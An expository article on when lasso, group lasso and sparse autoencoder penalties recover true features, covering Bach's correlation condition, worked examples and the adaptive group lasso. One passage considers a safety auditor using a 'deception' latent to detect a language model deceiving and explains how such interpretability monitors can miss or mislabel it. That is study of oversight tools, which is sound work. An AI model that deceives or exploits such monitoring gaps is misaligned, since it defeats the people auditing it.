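# When Structured Sparsity Penalties Recover True Features and When They Only Look Clean

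## Sparsity penalties, groups and what counts as a true feature

A sparsity penalty is a term added to a model's objective that pushes the fitted model to explain the data with only a few of the available parts. A structured sparsity penalty applies to groups of parts and keeps or drops each group as a whole. Statisticians developed both kinds for regression in the 1990s and 2000s, chiefly to find which of many measured variables matter. More recently, researchers who study the inside of neural networks have used the same penalties to break a network's internal activity into pieces that a person can name. Both uses yield a short list that is easy to read whether or not its items produced the data, and much theory and experiment concerns how to tell whether they did.

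### The lasso and the group lasso

Suppose a hospital has measured 500 things about each of 200 patients and wants to predict blood pressure, for which only a dozen of the 500 matter. Linear regression predicts the response $y$ by a weighted sum $Xw$, where $X$ has one row per patient and one column per variable. With more variables than patients, infinitely many choices of the weights $w$ typically fit the data perfectly, and most of them use nearly every variable. Trying every subset of variables is hopeless, because each extra variable doubles the number of subsets. Robert Tibshirani's lasso of 1996 replaces the search with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights:

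$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{2n}\|y-Xw\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_{j}|w_j|$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Many weights in the solution are exactly zero, and the variables with nonzero weights form the support.

Variables often come in bundles. A patient's blood group has four possible values, which a regression encodes as three columns of zeros and ones, and to keep one of the three columns while dropping the others makes little sense. Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, found two faults in the plain lasso here. It judges each column on its own strength and so often selects more factors than necessary. Its answer also changes when someone encodes the same factor by a different but equally valid set of columns. Their remedy, which Bakin had proposed in 1999, is the group lasso:

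$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{2n}\|y-Xw\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_{g}d_g\|w_g\|_2$$

The vector $w_g$ holds the weights of group $g$, and $\|w_g\|_2$ is its Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The factor $d_g$ is a fixed positive number, which Yuan and Lin set to $\sqrt{p_g}$ for a group of $p_g$ columns. If every group has one member, the formula reduces to the lasso. The penalty can set all of a group's weights to zero because it uses the norm rather than its square.

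### Why a corner at zero removes a group

Suppose the data alone would set a coefficient to $u$, and choosing another value $w$ increases the fitting error by $\frac12(u-w)^2$. A squared penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}w^2$ is flat at zero, so a small step away from zero adds almost nothing to the penalty. The solution, $u/(1+\mu)$, shrinks $u$ toward zero but is exactly zero only if $u$ is. The penalty $\theta|w|$ has a corner at zero, so it grows at rate $\theta$ as soon as $w$ leaves zero, while the fitting error falls at a rate of at most $|u|$. When $|u|\le\theta$, moving away from zero can't reduce the sum of the two, and the coefficient stays at exactly zero.

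The length of a vector has such a corner in every direction. Over a plane, the graph of $\|w\|_2$ is a cone standing on its tip. If the data would put a group at the vector $z$, a step from the origin costs $\theta$ per unit whichever way it goes, and the best rate at which the fit can improve is $\|z\|_2$, in the direction of $z$ itself. So the entire vector stays at zero when $\|z\|_2\le\theta$. Away from its tip the cone is smooth, with no crease along the axes that would push a single member of the group to zero. From the slopes at the corner, Bach, Jenatton and colleagues (2011), in *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties*, derive the exact solution, the block soft-threshold:

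$$\operatorname{sh}_\theta(z)=\max\left(1-\frac{\theta}{\|z\|_2},\,0\right)z$$

Let $\theta=2$ and $z=(3,4)$, which has length 5. The factor is $1-2/5=0.6$, so the result is $(1.8,\,2.4)$, which has length 3 and the same direction as $z$. The vector $(0.9,\,1.2)$ becomes $(0,0)$ because its length, 1.5, is less than $\theta$. The lasso applies the threshold to each entry separately, so it would turn $(3,4)$ into $(1,2)$, which points in a different direction. It would turn $(3,\,1.5)$ into $(1,0)$, setting only one entry of the pair to zero.

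Grouping combines evidence across entries. Four entries of 1.2 have a joint length of 2.4, so together they pass a threshold of 2 that none of them passes alone. Yuan and Lin's factor $\sqrt{p_g}$ offsets this advantage by raising the threshold for larger groups. The example also shows shrinkage, since the surviving vector lost exactly $\theta$ of its length and would have lost the same amount if it were a true effect measured without noise. A penalty strong enough to remove every spurious group therefore underestimates the true effects and removes the weak ones.

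When the columns are uncorrelated, the formula gives each group's weights independently of the other groups. In general, Yuan and Lin apply it to the groups in turn, each time computing $z$ from what the other groups leave unexplained. Because shrinkage leaves part of a true group's effect unexplained, an irrelevant group that correlates with the true one can pick up the remainder. Bach (2007), in *Consistency of the Group Lasso and Multiple Kernel Learning*, proved that when such correlations exceed the limit set by the irrepresentable condition, the group lasso cannot converge to both the right groups and the right weights, however much data there is.

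### When the directions are unknown too

In a regression, each column of $X$ is a measured variable, such as age. Bach, Mairal and colleagues (2011) point out in *Structured sparsity through convex optimization* that signal processing uses the same equation with different letters. A data vector $x$ replaces $y$, a dictionary matrix $D$ replaces $X$, and a code $a$ replaces $w$. The task is to write $x$ as a weighted sum of a few columns of $D$.

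Dictionary learning starts when nobody supplies $D$. Given many data vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$, one looks for the directions and the codes together:

$$\min_{D,\,a_1,\dots,a_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac12\|x_i-Da_i\|_2^2+\lambda\|a_i\|_1\right)\quad\text{with every column } \|d_j\|_2\le 1$$

The symbol $\|a\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values, as in the lasso. Without the limit on column length, one could double every column and halve every code, which would halve the penalty without changing the fit. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) ranks learning the dictionary and codes together as a harder problem than finding codes for a given matrix. Bach, Mairal and their co-authors attribute the difficulty to the objective not being jointly convex in $D$ and the codes. It is convex in the codes when $D$ is fixed, meaning that it has no local minimum worse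 than the best one, and convex in $D$ when the codes are fixed. Because it is not jointly convex, training runs with different starting points can end in different dictionaries. The learned columns are also unlabeled and in arbitrary order.

In work on neural networks the data vectors are activations: the lists of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that a layer produces for each word or image patch. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, assumed that each activation vector is a sparse sum of unknown directions belonging to the network, and that the network has more such directions than the vector has dimensions. Researchers call this crowding superposition. To find the directions they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one wide hidden layer that learns to rebuild its own input. In the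 most common notation it computes

$$a=\operatorname{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets. Each hidden unit is a latent. It has an activation $a_j$ and a decoder direction, which is column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and these columns together are the dictionary. The lasso solves a fresh optimisation problem for every $x$. An SAE produces its code in one pass through a fixed encoder, so the code may be worse than the best one that the same dictionary allows.

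The L1 form of the SAE minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|a\|_1$. Its sparsity is usually measured by L0, the average number of latents active on an input, which $\lambda$ controls only indirectly. As in the lasso, the L1 penalty causes shrinkage, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) describe in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* as a systematic underestimate of activations. The TopK form has no penalty. It keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is in effect $K$. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used this rule to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. TopK avoids the L1 shrinkage, but researchers have to choose $K$ without knowing how many features are really active on a given input.

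Many papers use "feature" both for a latent and for the thing the latent is meant to capture. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) usefully separates the two. A latent is a product of training. In a simulation, a true feature is a variable, direction or subspace that the experimenter used to generate the data, so it is known in advance. In a real network, it is one that the network represents and uses, and there is no known set of true features to check the latents against.

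### Groups inside neural networks

The oldest kind of group carries over directly from regression and contains all the weights that connect one input variable to the units of the first hidden layer. If the penalty brings the whole group to zero, the network can no longer respond to that variable. Removing weights one by one would usually leave the variable connected to at least one unit.

A crosscoder is an SAE with one shared code and a separate decoder for each of two models, so every latent has two decoder vectors. A penalty on the sum of their lengths can shrink every entry of one vector to zero, which makes the latent look specific to one model.

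Latents can also form groups. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows an example from the language model Mistral-7B, whose activations for the names of the months lie on a ring. A ring needs at least two dimensions, so a single latent, which has only one direction and a strength, cannot represent it. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which studies vision models, therefore groups latents into blocks. One of its designs applies the block soft-threshold given above to each block, and two others keep the $k$ blocks whose codes are longest. The length of a block's code shows whether a feature is present, and the position inside the block shows which version of it, the way a point on the ring stands for a particular month. The penalty depends only on the length, so one can rotate the directions within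 a block without making the solution worse. Such a method can therefore at best recover the subspace, not a particular set of axes in it. Yuan and Lin wanted the same invariance for the columns that encode a factor.

When a group consists of the weights leaving an input, the architecture determines which weights belong to it. For a block, the researcher fixes only the number of directions, and training determines the directions themselves. Bach's theorem concerns linear regression with groups known and fixed in advance, so applying it to a deep network or a learned block requires further argument.

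### Three questions behind the word "recovery"

Statisticians judge sparse methods by several standards. Bach, Mairal and their co-authors list closeness to the true weights, choice of the true support, and accuracy of prediction. A method can predict accurately and still choose the wrong support. When the dictionary is learned and the data come from a network, "recovery" can mean three things. *Support recovery* means that, given the dictionary, the code identifies the true features present in an input. *Dictionary recovery* means that the learned directions or subspaces are the true ones, apart from their order. *Use* means that the network's later computation depends on what the latents represent.

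A simulation by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso shows that an SAE can have the right dictionary and still get the support wrong. They planted 50 orthogonal directions in a 100-dimensional space, with correlated activity and an average of 11 active at a time. They then built an SAE whose dictionary consisted of exactly those 50 directions, but limited it to 5 active latents. On a typical input, its support must be wrong because about six active features have to be left at zero. This SAE had a mean squared error of 4.88. An SAE trained under the same limit reached 2.73, but its latents each mixed several correlated features, an error known as hedging. Comparing the two by L0 and reconstruction would therefore favor the SAE with the wrong dictionary. With L0 set to 11, the trained SAE learned the planted directions exactly, so the error came from the limit rather than from dictionary learning itself.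 In a real network, the true number of active features is unknown.

An autoencoder can even achieve perfect sparsity and reconstruction without finding any structure. Gao and colleagues describe an infinitely wide one with $K=1$ that does this by placing a latent at every point of the activation space, so that one active latent reconstructs any activation. Reconstruction scores for real SAEs also depend heavily on the scale used. When the same researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their 16-million-latent SAE, it scored 98.2% on a scale where 0% means setting the activations to zero. On another scale, the resulting loss in predicting text matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. An SAE with a high score on the first scale could still be missing many features that matter to the network.

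An easy description is weaker evidence than it seems that a latent is a true feature. In the procedure that Cunningham and colleagues used, a language model reads texts on which a latent is active, writes a description, and then uses the description to predict the latent's activations on other texts. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. This score can mislead, as Gao and colleagues show with an example from Bills and colleagues, who introduced the procedure in 2023 and applied it to a language model's own neurons, without an SAE. One neuron was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every instance of "stop" still scored high. Even with a better score, a direction could follow a nameable pattern in the text without any later layer using it, because activations are computed from text. The test also scores latents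 one at a time, so it can miss splitting, where one true feature is spread over several latents.

To show that a network uses a feature, researchers must change the network's activations and observe the output. Cunningham and colleagues did this with sentences in which the model must name the person who receives something. They ran the model on a version with a different name, copied the activations of selected latents into the original run, and measured how close the output came to that of the altered sentence. The SAE needed fewer such edits than principal component analysis, a standard method without a sparsity penalty. In another test, they removed a latent that was active on apostrophes, and the score for "s" as the next token fell the most. These experiments show that the edited directions affect behaviour, but not that each direction is a single true feature, since editing a latent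 that mixes two features also changes the output.

The three failures have different consequences for a safety auditor. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts nobody specified beforehand, and they include undesirable behaviours of language models among the things to look for. Suppose an auditor finds a latent labelled "deception". If support recovery fails, the latent may be zero on an input where the model deceives. This can happen through absorption, in which a more specific latent has taken over part of a general one's content. If dictionary recovery fails, the latent may combine deception with fiction, and suppressing it would spoil the model's stories. If the network does not use the direction, the latent may follow text about lying while the model's own conduct depends on something else, and switching the latent off would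 not change that conduct.

Peng and colleagues offer a partial remedy for this unreliability. Once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and test the hypothesis without the latent. This catches false leads but not concepts for which the SAE never learned a latent, so researchers whose audit finds nothing still need separate evidence that the dictionary was complete.

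## The correlation condition for choosing the right groups

A regression with known columns and groups is the easiest setting for studying whether a sparsity penalty finds the true features. A true feature here is a variable or group with a nonzero coefficient in the model that generated the data. Even in this setting, the group lasso can fail to find the right groups however large the sample is. Bach derived a number for each irrelevant group that shows when this happens. The derivation is short, and three variables are enough to follow it.

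Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be uncorrelated variables with variance 1, and let $y$ be $X_1+X_2$ plus noise. A third variable has no effect on $y$ but has correlation 0.6 with each of the other two:

$$X_3=0.6\,X_1+0.6\,X_2+e$$

The remainder $e$ has variance 0.28 and is unrelated to everything else. The correct selection is $X_1$ and $X_2$, each with coefficient 1. The example needs more than two variables because, with only two and a suitable $\lambda$, the lasso selects correctly in large samples, as Zou (2006) showed in *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties*.

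### From the optimality conditions to the limit

Write $J$ for the set of true, or active, groups. The matrix $\Sigma_{JJ}$ holds the covariances among their variables, and $\Sigma_{iJ}$ holds the covariances between an inactive group $i$ and the active ones. Let $\hat w$ be the group lasso's estimate and $r=y-X\hat w$ the residual, the part of $y$ that the estimate leaves unexplained. At the minimum of the objective, no small change in a group's coefficients can improve the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. In Bach's analysis this comes to two conditions:

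$$\operatorname{cov}(X_j,r)=\lambda d_j\frac{\hat w_j}{\|\hat w_j\|}\ \text{ for each selected group } j,\qquad \|\operatorname{cov}(X_i,r)\|\le\lambda d_i\ \text{ for each dropped group } i$$

A selected group always has some covariance with the residual, because the penalty shrinks its coefficients away from their best-fitting values. A dropped group stays at zero only if the norm of its covariance with the residual is at most $\lambda d_i$, the slope of the penalty as the group's coefficients move away from zero.

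Now suppose that the estimate contains exactly the active groups, and leave the noise aside for a moment. The residual is then $X_J(w_J-\hat w_J)$, the part of the true effect that shrinkage removed. Let $u$ stack the vectors $d_j\hat w_j/\|\hat w_j\|$ over the active groups. The condition for selected groups becomes $\Sigma_{JJ}(w_J-\hat w_J)=\lambda u$, so the shrinkage is

$$w_J-\hat w_J=\lambda\,\Sigma_{JJ}^{-1}u$$

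This missing piece has covariance $\lambda\,\Sigma_{iJ}\Sigma_{JJ}^{-1}u$ with the inactive group $i$. For the group to stay out, the length of that vector must not exceed $\lambda d_i$. The $\lambda$ on each side cancels, which leaves

$$v_i=\frac{1}{d_i}\left\|\Sigma_{iJ}\Sigma_{JJ}^{-1}u\right\|\le 1$$

As $\lambda$ tends to zero, the estimated directions approach the true ones, so $u$ stacks $d_jw_j/\|w_j\|$. For the lasso, where every group has one member and every weight is 1, $u$ contains the signs of the true coefficients. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, named the condition in this case the irrepresentable condition. The product $\Sigma_{iJ}\Sigma_{JJ}^{-1}$ contains the coefficients from regressing the inactive variable on the active ones, and the active variables must not "represent" too much of the inactive one.

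In the example, $\Sigma_{JJ}$ is the identity matrix, $u=(1,1)$ and $\Sigma_{3J}=(0.6,\,0.6)$, so $v_3=1.2$ and the lasso fails. With $\lambda=0.1$, the fit that uses only the true pair has coefficients $(0.9,\,0.9)$ and leaves $0.1X_1+0.1X_2$ unexplained. That remainder has covariance 0.12 with $X_3$, which is more than the 0.1 needed to keep $X_3$ out. Solving the equations for all three variables gives, for any $\lambda$ below 0.7,

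$$\hat w=(1-1.43\lambda,\ \ 1-1.43\lambda,\ \ 0.71\lambda)$$

At $\lambda=0.5$ the irrelevant variable has the largest coefficient of the three. Between 0.7 and 1.2 it is the only variable left, because its covariance with $y$ is 1.2 and each true variable's is 1. Above 1.2 the model is empty. So the lasso doesn't select the correct pair at any value of $\lambda$. Zhao and Yu saw the same pattern in a simulation with 1,000 observations, in which the third variable had correlation 2/3 with each true one and $v_3$ was 4/3. As they relaxed the penalty, the irrelevant variable entered the model first and stayed in it.

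The number 1.2 is also the ratio of the penalty removed to the penalty added when $X_3$ partly replaces the true features. Suppose we add a small amount $\delta$ of $X_3$ and subtract $0.6\delta$ from each true coefficient. The fit hardly changes, because the only difference is the term $\delta e$, whose effect on the squared error is of order $\delta^2$. The penalty rises by $\lambda\delta$ for $X_3$ and falls by $1.2\lambda\delta$ for the other two, so a small substitution always lowers the objective. The coefficient of $X_3$ is an artifact of the penalty, because it is proportional to $\lambda$ and would be zero without the penalty.

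### What the theorems state

Bach assumes independent data points with finite fourth moments, an invertible covariance matrix, and some noise around the best linear prediction. He keeps the number of groups fixed while the sample grows, so cases with more groups than samples need other theorems. The true relation may be nonlinear, in which case $w$ stands for the coefficients of the best linear predictor, and the "right" groups are those that appear in it.

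His Theorem 2 gives the sufficient condition. If $v_i<1$ for every inactive group, and $\lambda_n$ is any sequence with $\lambda_n\to0$ and $\lambda_n\sqrt n\to\infty$, then $\hat w$ converges in probability to $w$, and the probability of selecting exactly the groups in $J$ tends to 1. Theorem 3 gives the necessary condition. If there is any sequence $\lambda_n$ for which $\hat w$ converges to $w$ and the selected set converges to $J$ in probability, then $v_i\le1$ for every inactive group. The sequence may depend on the data, so the theorem covers every way of tuning $\lambda$, including cross-validation.

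The two theorems leave open the case where the largest $v_i$ is exactly 1. The lasso has no such gap, since Yuan and Lin proved in 2007 that the strict inequality is necessary as well as sufficient. A single coefficient has only two directions, plus and minus, so once the estimate is close to the truth, its sign is correct and $u$ stops changing. A group of two or more coefficients can point in a continuum of directions, and the estimated direction keeps moving slightly with $\lambda$ and with the data. When $v_i$ is exactly 1, this slight movement determines whether the group lasso succeeds. Bach's Theorem 4 shows that it still succeeds if shrinkage turns the estimate in a direction that lowers $v_i$, provided $\lambda_n$ shrinks more slowly than $n^{-1/4}$. Bach adds that this refinement has less practical significance than the two main theorems. A value of exactly 1 is unlikely in real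 data.

Both theorems concern recovering the right groups and the right coefficients together, and the coefficients are right only if $\lambda_n$ tends to zero. Someone who wants only the groups can let $\lambda_n$ tend to a positive value $\lambda_0$. By Proposition 5, selection is then consistent if and only if the solution at $\lambda_0$ with unlimited data has the right groups. So the group lasso can sometimes find the right groups even when some $v_i$ exceeds 1, but the coefficients stay wrong. Bach's simulations, with four groups of two variables and two groups active, include such a case, and also one in which no $\lambda$ gives both the right groups and the right coefficients. In the three-variable example, a positive $\lambda_0$ does not help, because the solution never consists of the true pair alone.

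Three papers on the plain lasso reached closely related conditions. Zhao and Yu required the estimate to have the right signs as well as the right support, and proved that $v_i$ must be below 1. Their "weak" condition is $v_i<1$ at each sample size, whereas Bach uses "weak" for $v_i\le1$. Zou required only the right support, so his necessary condition is easier to meet. It requires $|\Sigma_{iJ}\Sigma_{JJ}^{-1}s|\le1$ for *some* list of signs $s$, not necessarily the true one. In the example, the signs $(1,-1)$ satisfy this condition, so Zou's theorem alone would not rule out the lasso there, although the explicit solution does.

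Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, gave exact conditions for a given sample and a given draw of the noise. When the noise is zero, they reduce to the same inequality and a requirement on the size of the true coefficients. *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) explains that this inequality, the irrepresentable condition, keeps false variables out, while a minimum size for the true coefficients ensures that shrinkage does not remove them. For groups, Gauraha and Parui (2016), in *Efficient Clustering of Correlated Variables and Variable Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Models*, note that only one coefficient in each active group has to be large enough.

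### What grouping, weights and signs change

If the active pair in the example forms a single group and $X_3$ forms its own group with weight 1, the correlations stay the same but $u$ changes.

| Penalty on the active pair | True coefficients | $v_3$ | Selects the right variables? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate variables (lasso) | $(1,1)$ | 1.2 | No |
| One group, weight 1 | $(1,1)$ | 0.85 | Yes |
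| One group, weight $\sqrt2$ | $(1,1)$ | 1.2 | No |
| Any of these | $(1,-1)$ | 0 | Yes |

With weight 1 on the pair, $u$ is the unit vector $(0.71,\,0.71)$ instead of $(1,1)$, and $v_3$ falls to $0.6\times1.41=0.85$. Taking 0.6 off each true coefficient now reduces the penalty by only 0.85, while a unit of $X_3$ still adds 1, so the substitution no longer lowers the total penalty. This success doesn't depend on the correlation being 0.6. If $X_3$ has correlation $\rho$ with each member of the pair, then $v_3=\sqrt2\,\rho$, which reaches 1 only when $X_3$ becomes an exact combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$.

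The usual weight, however, is the square root of the group's size, which is $\sqrt2$ for the pair. With that weight, $v_3$ returns to 1.2, and the solution is identical to the lasso's at every $\lambda$. Grouping therefore helped only because it lowered the penalty on the true pair relative to $X_3$, and a lower penalty can just as easily favor an irrelevant group. Suppose instead that $X_3$ is the true variable and the pair is irrelevant. The value for the pair is then 0.85 with weight 1 and 0.6 with weight $\sqrt2$, so the lower weight, which helped when the pair was true, leaves less room for error when it is irrelevant. No fixed weights are best in both cases, so choosing the best weights requires knowing which groups are active.

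When the true coefficients are $(1,-1)$, $v_3$ falls to zero under all three penalties. Shifting weight from one true coefficient to $X_3$ would increase the size of the other by the same amount, so the exchange does not lower the penalty. Yet the correlations among the variables are the same as in the failing case. The correlation matrix alone is therefore not enough to establish the condition, unless we require it to hold for every pattern of signs. For the lasso, this stricter requirement is that the absolute values of the coefficients from regressing each irrelevant variable on the true ones sum to less than 1.

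For the group lasso, the condition depends on the relative sizes of the true coefficients within a group as well as their signs. If the true coefficients are $(6,1)$, the lasso's value is still 1.2, but the value for one group with weight $\sqrt2$ drops to 0.98, just inside the limit. Grouping can thus help even at the customary weight when the members of a group have unequal effects. Bach gives a version of the condition that covers every possible direction of the active groups, but unlike the lasso's version it has no closed formula, so he uses upper bounds instead. Even computing these bounds requires knowing the set $J$, which the analyst is trying to find.

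### Why more data does not help

$v_i$ depends only on population covariances and true coefficients, so it does not change with the sample size. More observations bring the sample covariances closer to $\Sigma$, and so the estimate gets closer to the solution that contains the wrong variable.

In a sample of $n$ observations, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ adds a random term with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{0.28/n}$ to the covariance between $X_3$ and the residual. The lasso selects the right pair if the total, $1.2\lambda$ plus this term, lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, so the random term must fall between $-2.2\lambda$ and $-0.2\lambda$. If $\lambda$ shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, as Theorem 2 requires, the random term becomes too small to reach that range, and the probability of correct selection tends to zero. If $\lambda$ shrinks faster, the random term is usually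 too large. For $\lambda=\lambda_0/\sqrt n$, Bach's Proposition 6 gives a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1. In the example, the best choice, $\lambda_0=0.53\sigma$, yields the right pair in about 41% of samples, whether $n$ is a thousand or a million.

In large samples, a suitable $\lambda$ exists exactly when the random term is negative, so an analyst who knew the true model and chose the best $\lambda$ for each sample would succeed half the time. Zou's simulation matches this reasoning. He gave three active variables coefficients of 5.6 and pairwise correlations of −0.39, and added one irrelevant variable that had a correlation of 0.23 with each. For each setting, he simulated 100 data sets and checked whether any lasso solution selected the right model. One did in 55% of data sets with 60 observations, 51% with 120 and 53% with 300, even though he also lowered the noise as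 the sample grew.

Here $v$ is about 3.1, even though a correlation of 0.23 would look harmless in most data analyses. The active variables are negatively correlated, so their sum varies little and $\Sigma_{JJ}^{-1}$ amplifies the shrinkage. Each true coefficient loses about $4.5\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$, and the irrelevant variable picks up part of the signal this leaves unexplained. Checking only how strongly suspicious variables correlate with the selected ones can miss this problem.

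When the condition holds with some margin, ordinary amounts of data suffice. For uncorrelated Gaussian variables, Wainwright found a sharp threshold at a sample size near $n=2s\log(p-s)+s+1$, where $p$ is the number of variables and $s$ the number that matter. The probability that the lasso finds the right support tends to 1 above this threshold, provided the true coefficients are not too small, and to 0 below it. For the hospital with 500 measurements, of which a dozen matter, the formula gives about 162 patients, and the hospital has 200. The formula describes large problems, so it is only a guide here, and correlated measurements change the constant or remove the guarantee.

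How often the condition holds depends on how many variables matter. Zhao and Yu proved that the lasso's condition holds if all correlations stay below $1/(2q-1)$ by a fixed proportion, where $q$ is the number of active variables. With 12 active variables the limit is 1/23, or about 0.04, which few sets of medical measurements would meet. The bound allows for the worst arrangement of correlations, so the condition can still hold in some strongly correlated designs. For example, it holds for any $q$ when the variables are ordered so that those $k$ places apart have correlation $\rho^k$, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1.

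Zhao and Yu also drew 1,000 random correlation matrices for each setting and counted how many met the condition when all true coefficients were positive. With 32 variables, 83% met it when 4 variables were active and 22% when 8 were. With 256 variables and 64 active, none met it. The share falls steeply as more variables become active, but these matrices contain strong chance correlations, so the percentages don't estimate how often real data would meet the condition.

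The limit at 1 is also a good guide in finite samples. Zhao and Yu ran another simulation with 100 observations and 32 variables, 5 of them active. One of the lasso's solutions nearly always had the right model when the largest $v_i$ was well under 0.8. This rarely happened when it was well over 1.3, because the noise seldom happens to keep all the irrelevant variables out at once. Bach ran the corresponding test for groups, using 10,000 random covariance matrices and 1,000 observations for each. When the largest $v_i$ was below 1, nearly every run produced a solution with the right groups and accurate coefficients. Such solutions became rarer as it rose above 1.

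### Good predictions from the wrong variables

In the example with $\lambda=0.1$, the lasso's coefficients are $(0.86,\,0.86,\,0.07)$. Excluding noise, its mean squared prediction error is 0.021, about 1% of the variance of $X_1+X_2$. A lasso fitted without $X_3$ would have an error of 0.020. Both errors shrink in proportion to $\lambda^2$, so a prediction test would hardly reveal that one model has an extra variable. The difference would matter to someone who changed $X_3$ alone, expecting $y$ to change, or who applied the model to a population in which $X_3$ is no longer correlated with the other two.

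Tuning for prediction makes selection worse for another reason, which applies even to uncorrelated variables. The best predictions come from a $\lambda$ of the same order as the noise, $1/\sqrt n$, because a larger one shrinks the true coefficients needlessly. Excluding every irrelevant variable requires a $\lambda$ much larger than the noise. Zou cites a proof by Meinshausen and Bühlmann that the $\lambda$ that is best for prediction selects many noise variables. In one of Zou's simulations, three of the eight variables mattered, and he chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which scores each candidate by its predictions on held-out data. With 60 observations, the lasso kept all three true variables and, in the median run, added two false ones.

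The lasso tends to select extra variables rather than miss true ones. The review *Least angle and $\ell_1$ penalized regression* (2008) concludes that, under much weaker conditions than exact selection requires, the selected variables include the true ones with high probability, along with some noise variables. It therefore recommends using the lasso as a filter, then applying a second procedure to choose among the variables that remain. Wei and Huang (2010), in *Consistent group selection in high-dimensional linear regression*, report the same tendency for the group lasso, which selects more groups than the true model contains. A well-tuned lasso is thus usually more reliable when it excludes a variable than when it includes one, as long as the variable's true effect would have been large enough to survive the shrinkage.

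### Why thresholded least squares escapes the condition

Ordinary least squares has no penalty and gives every variable a nonzero coefficient. Deleting every group whose coefficient vector is shorter than some threshold turns it into a selection method. When the number of variables is fixed, this method finds the right groups with probability tending to 1, and Bach points out that it needs no condition on the correlations beyond an invertible covariance matrix. According to Zhao and Yu, the threshold must tend to zero, but more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$.

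The reason is that correlation makes the least-squares coefficients noisier without biasing them, while the lasso's shrinkage biases the coefficient of $X_3$. In the example, with $n=100$ and $\sigma=1$, the least-squares coefficient of $X_3$ centers on zero with a standard deviation of 0.19, and the coefficients of the true features center on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.15. A threshold of 0.5 separates them in nearly every sample, and with 10,000 observations the standard deviations are a tenth as large. The lasso selects any feature whose coefficient is not exactly zero, so even a tiny systematic error in the coefficient of $X_3$ is enough to make the selection wrong.

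The irrepresentable condition is therefore a limit of the lasso, and other methods can select the right variables from the same data without it. *Model Selection for High-Dimensional Regression under the Generalized Irrepresentability Condition* (2013) states that there is no fundamental reason to assume the condition, whereas no method can reliably detect a coefficient much smaller than the noise. Even thresholding the lasso's own output can work. At $\lambda=0.1$, dropping coefficients below 0.5 in absolute value removes $X_3$, and refitting the other two variables by least squares undoes their shrinkage. According to *Quasi-Likelihood and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2012), such thresholding and refitting often improves selection under conditions much less restrictive than the irrepresentable one. It still requires a moderate $\lambda$, because at $\lambda=0.5$ the false variable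 has the largest coefficient and no threshold selects the right pair.

Thresholded least squares also has limits. When there are more variables than observations, as in the hospital example, least squares has no unique solution to threshold. The analyst also has to set the threshold below the smallest true effect without knowing how large that effect is. In Zhao and Yu's comparison, thresholding selected variables at least as well as the lasso in large samples, even where the irrepresentable condition held, but the lasso seemed to have an advantage in small samples.

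### The adaptive group lasso

The table of cases suggests a repair. The value $v_i$ falls when the weight on the inactive group rises and when the weights on the active groups fall. An analyst who knew $J$ could always choose weights that bring every $v_i$ below 1. The adaptive lasso, which Zou introduced, estimates such weights from the data, and Bach extended it to groups. The analyst first computes a preliminary estimate $\tilde w$ without a sparsity penalty, usually by least squares, and then runs the group lasso with

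$$d_j=\frac{1}{\|\tilde w_j\|^{\gamma}},\qquad\gamma>0$$

Groups with smaller first-step estimates get heavier penalties. In the example with 100 observations, the first estimate is typically near 1 for each true variable and around 0.19 in absolute value for $X_3$. With $\gamma=1$, the weights are about 1, 1 and 5.3, and $v_3$ drops from 1.2 to 0.23. As the sample grows, the first estimate for $X_3$ tends to zero, so its weight tends to infinity and $v_3$ tends to zero.

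Bach's Theorem 16 requires no correlation condition. He states it for the square of the whole penalty term, with strength $\mu_n$, which doesn't change the path of solutions. If $\mu_n$ shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$ but more slowly than $n^{-(1+\gamma)/2}$, the estimate converges to $w$ and the selected groups converge to $J$. The errors on the active groups also shrink at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$. The method avoids the conflict between prediction and selection by weighting groups differently. The weights converge to constants on active groups, so the shrinkage there becomes negligible compared with the noise, while on inactive groups they grow like $n^{\gamma/2}$, which makes the penalty much larger than the noise. With equal weights, a single $\lambda$ would have to be small enough to limit shrinkage on active groups and large enough to remove inactive ones.

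In Zou's simulation with four variables, the lasso's solutions included the right model about half the time. Those of the adaptive lasso with $\gamma=1$ included it in 67% of data sets with 60 observations, 89% with 120 and all of them with 300. The adaptive lasso did not always predict better, however. In another of his simulations, with three relevant variables out of eight and only 20 observations, its relative prediction error was 0.26 against the lasso's 0.41 when the noise was low, but 0.34 against 0.28 when the noise was high. The adaptive lasso computes its weights from a first estimate, and when that estimate is very noisy, the weights are mostly noise too.

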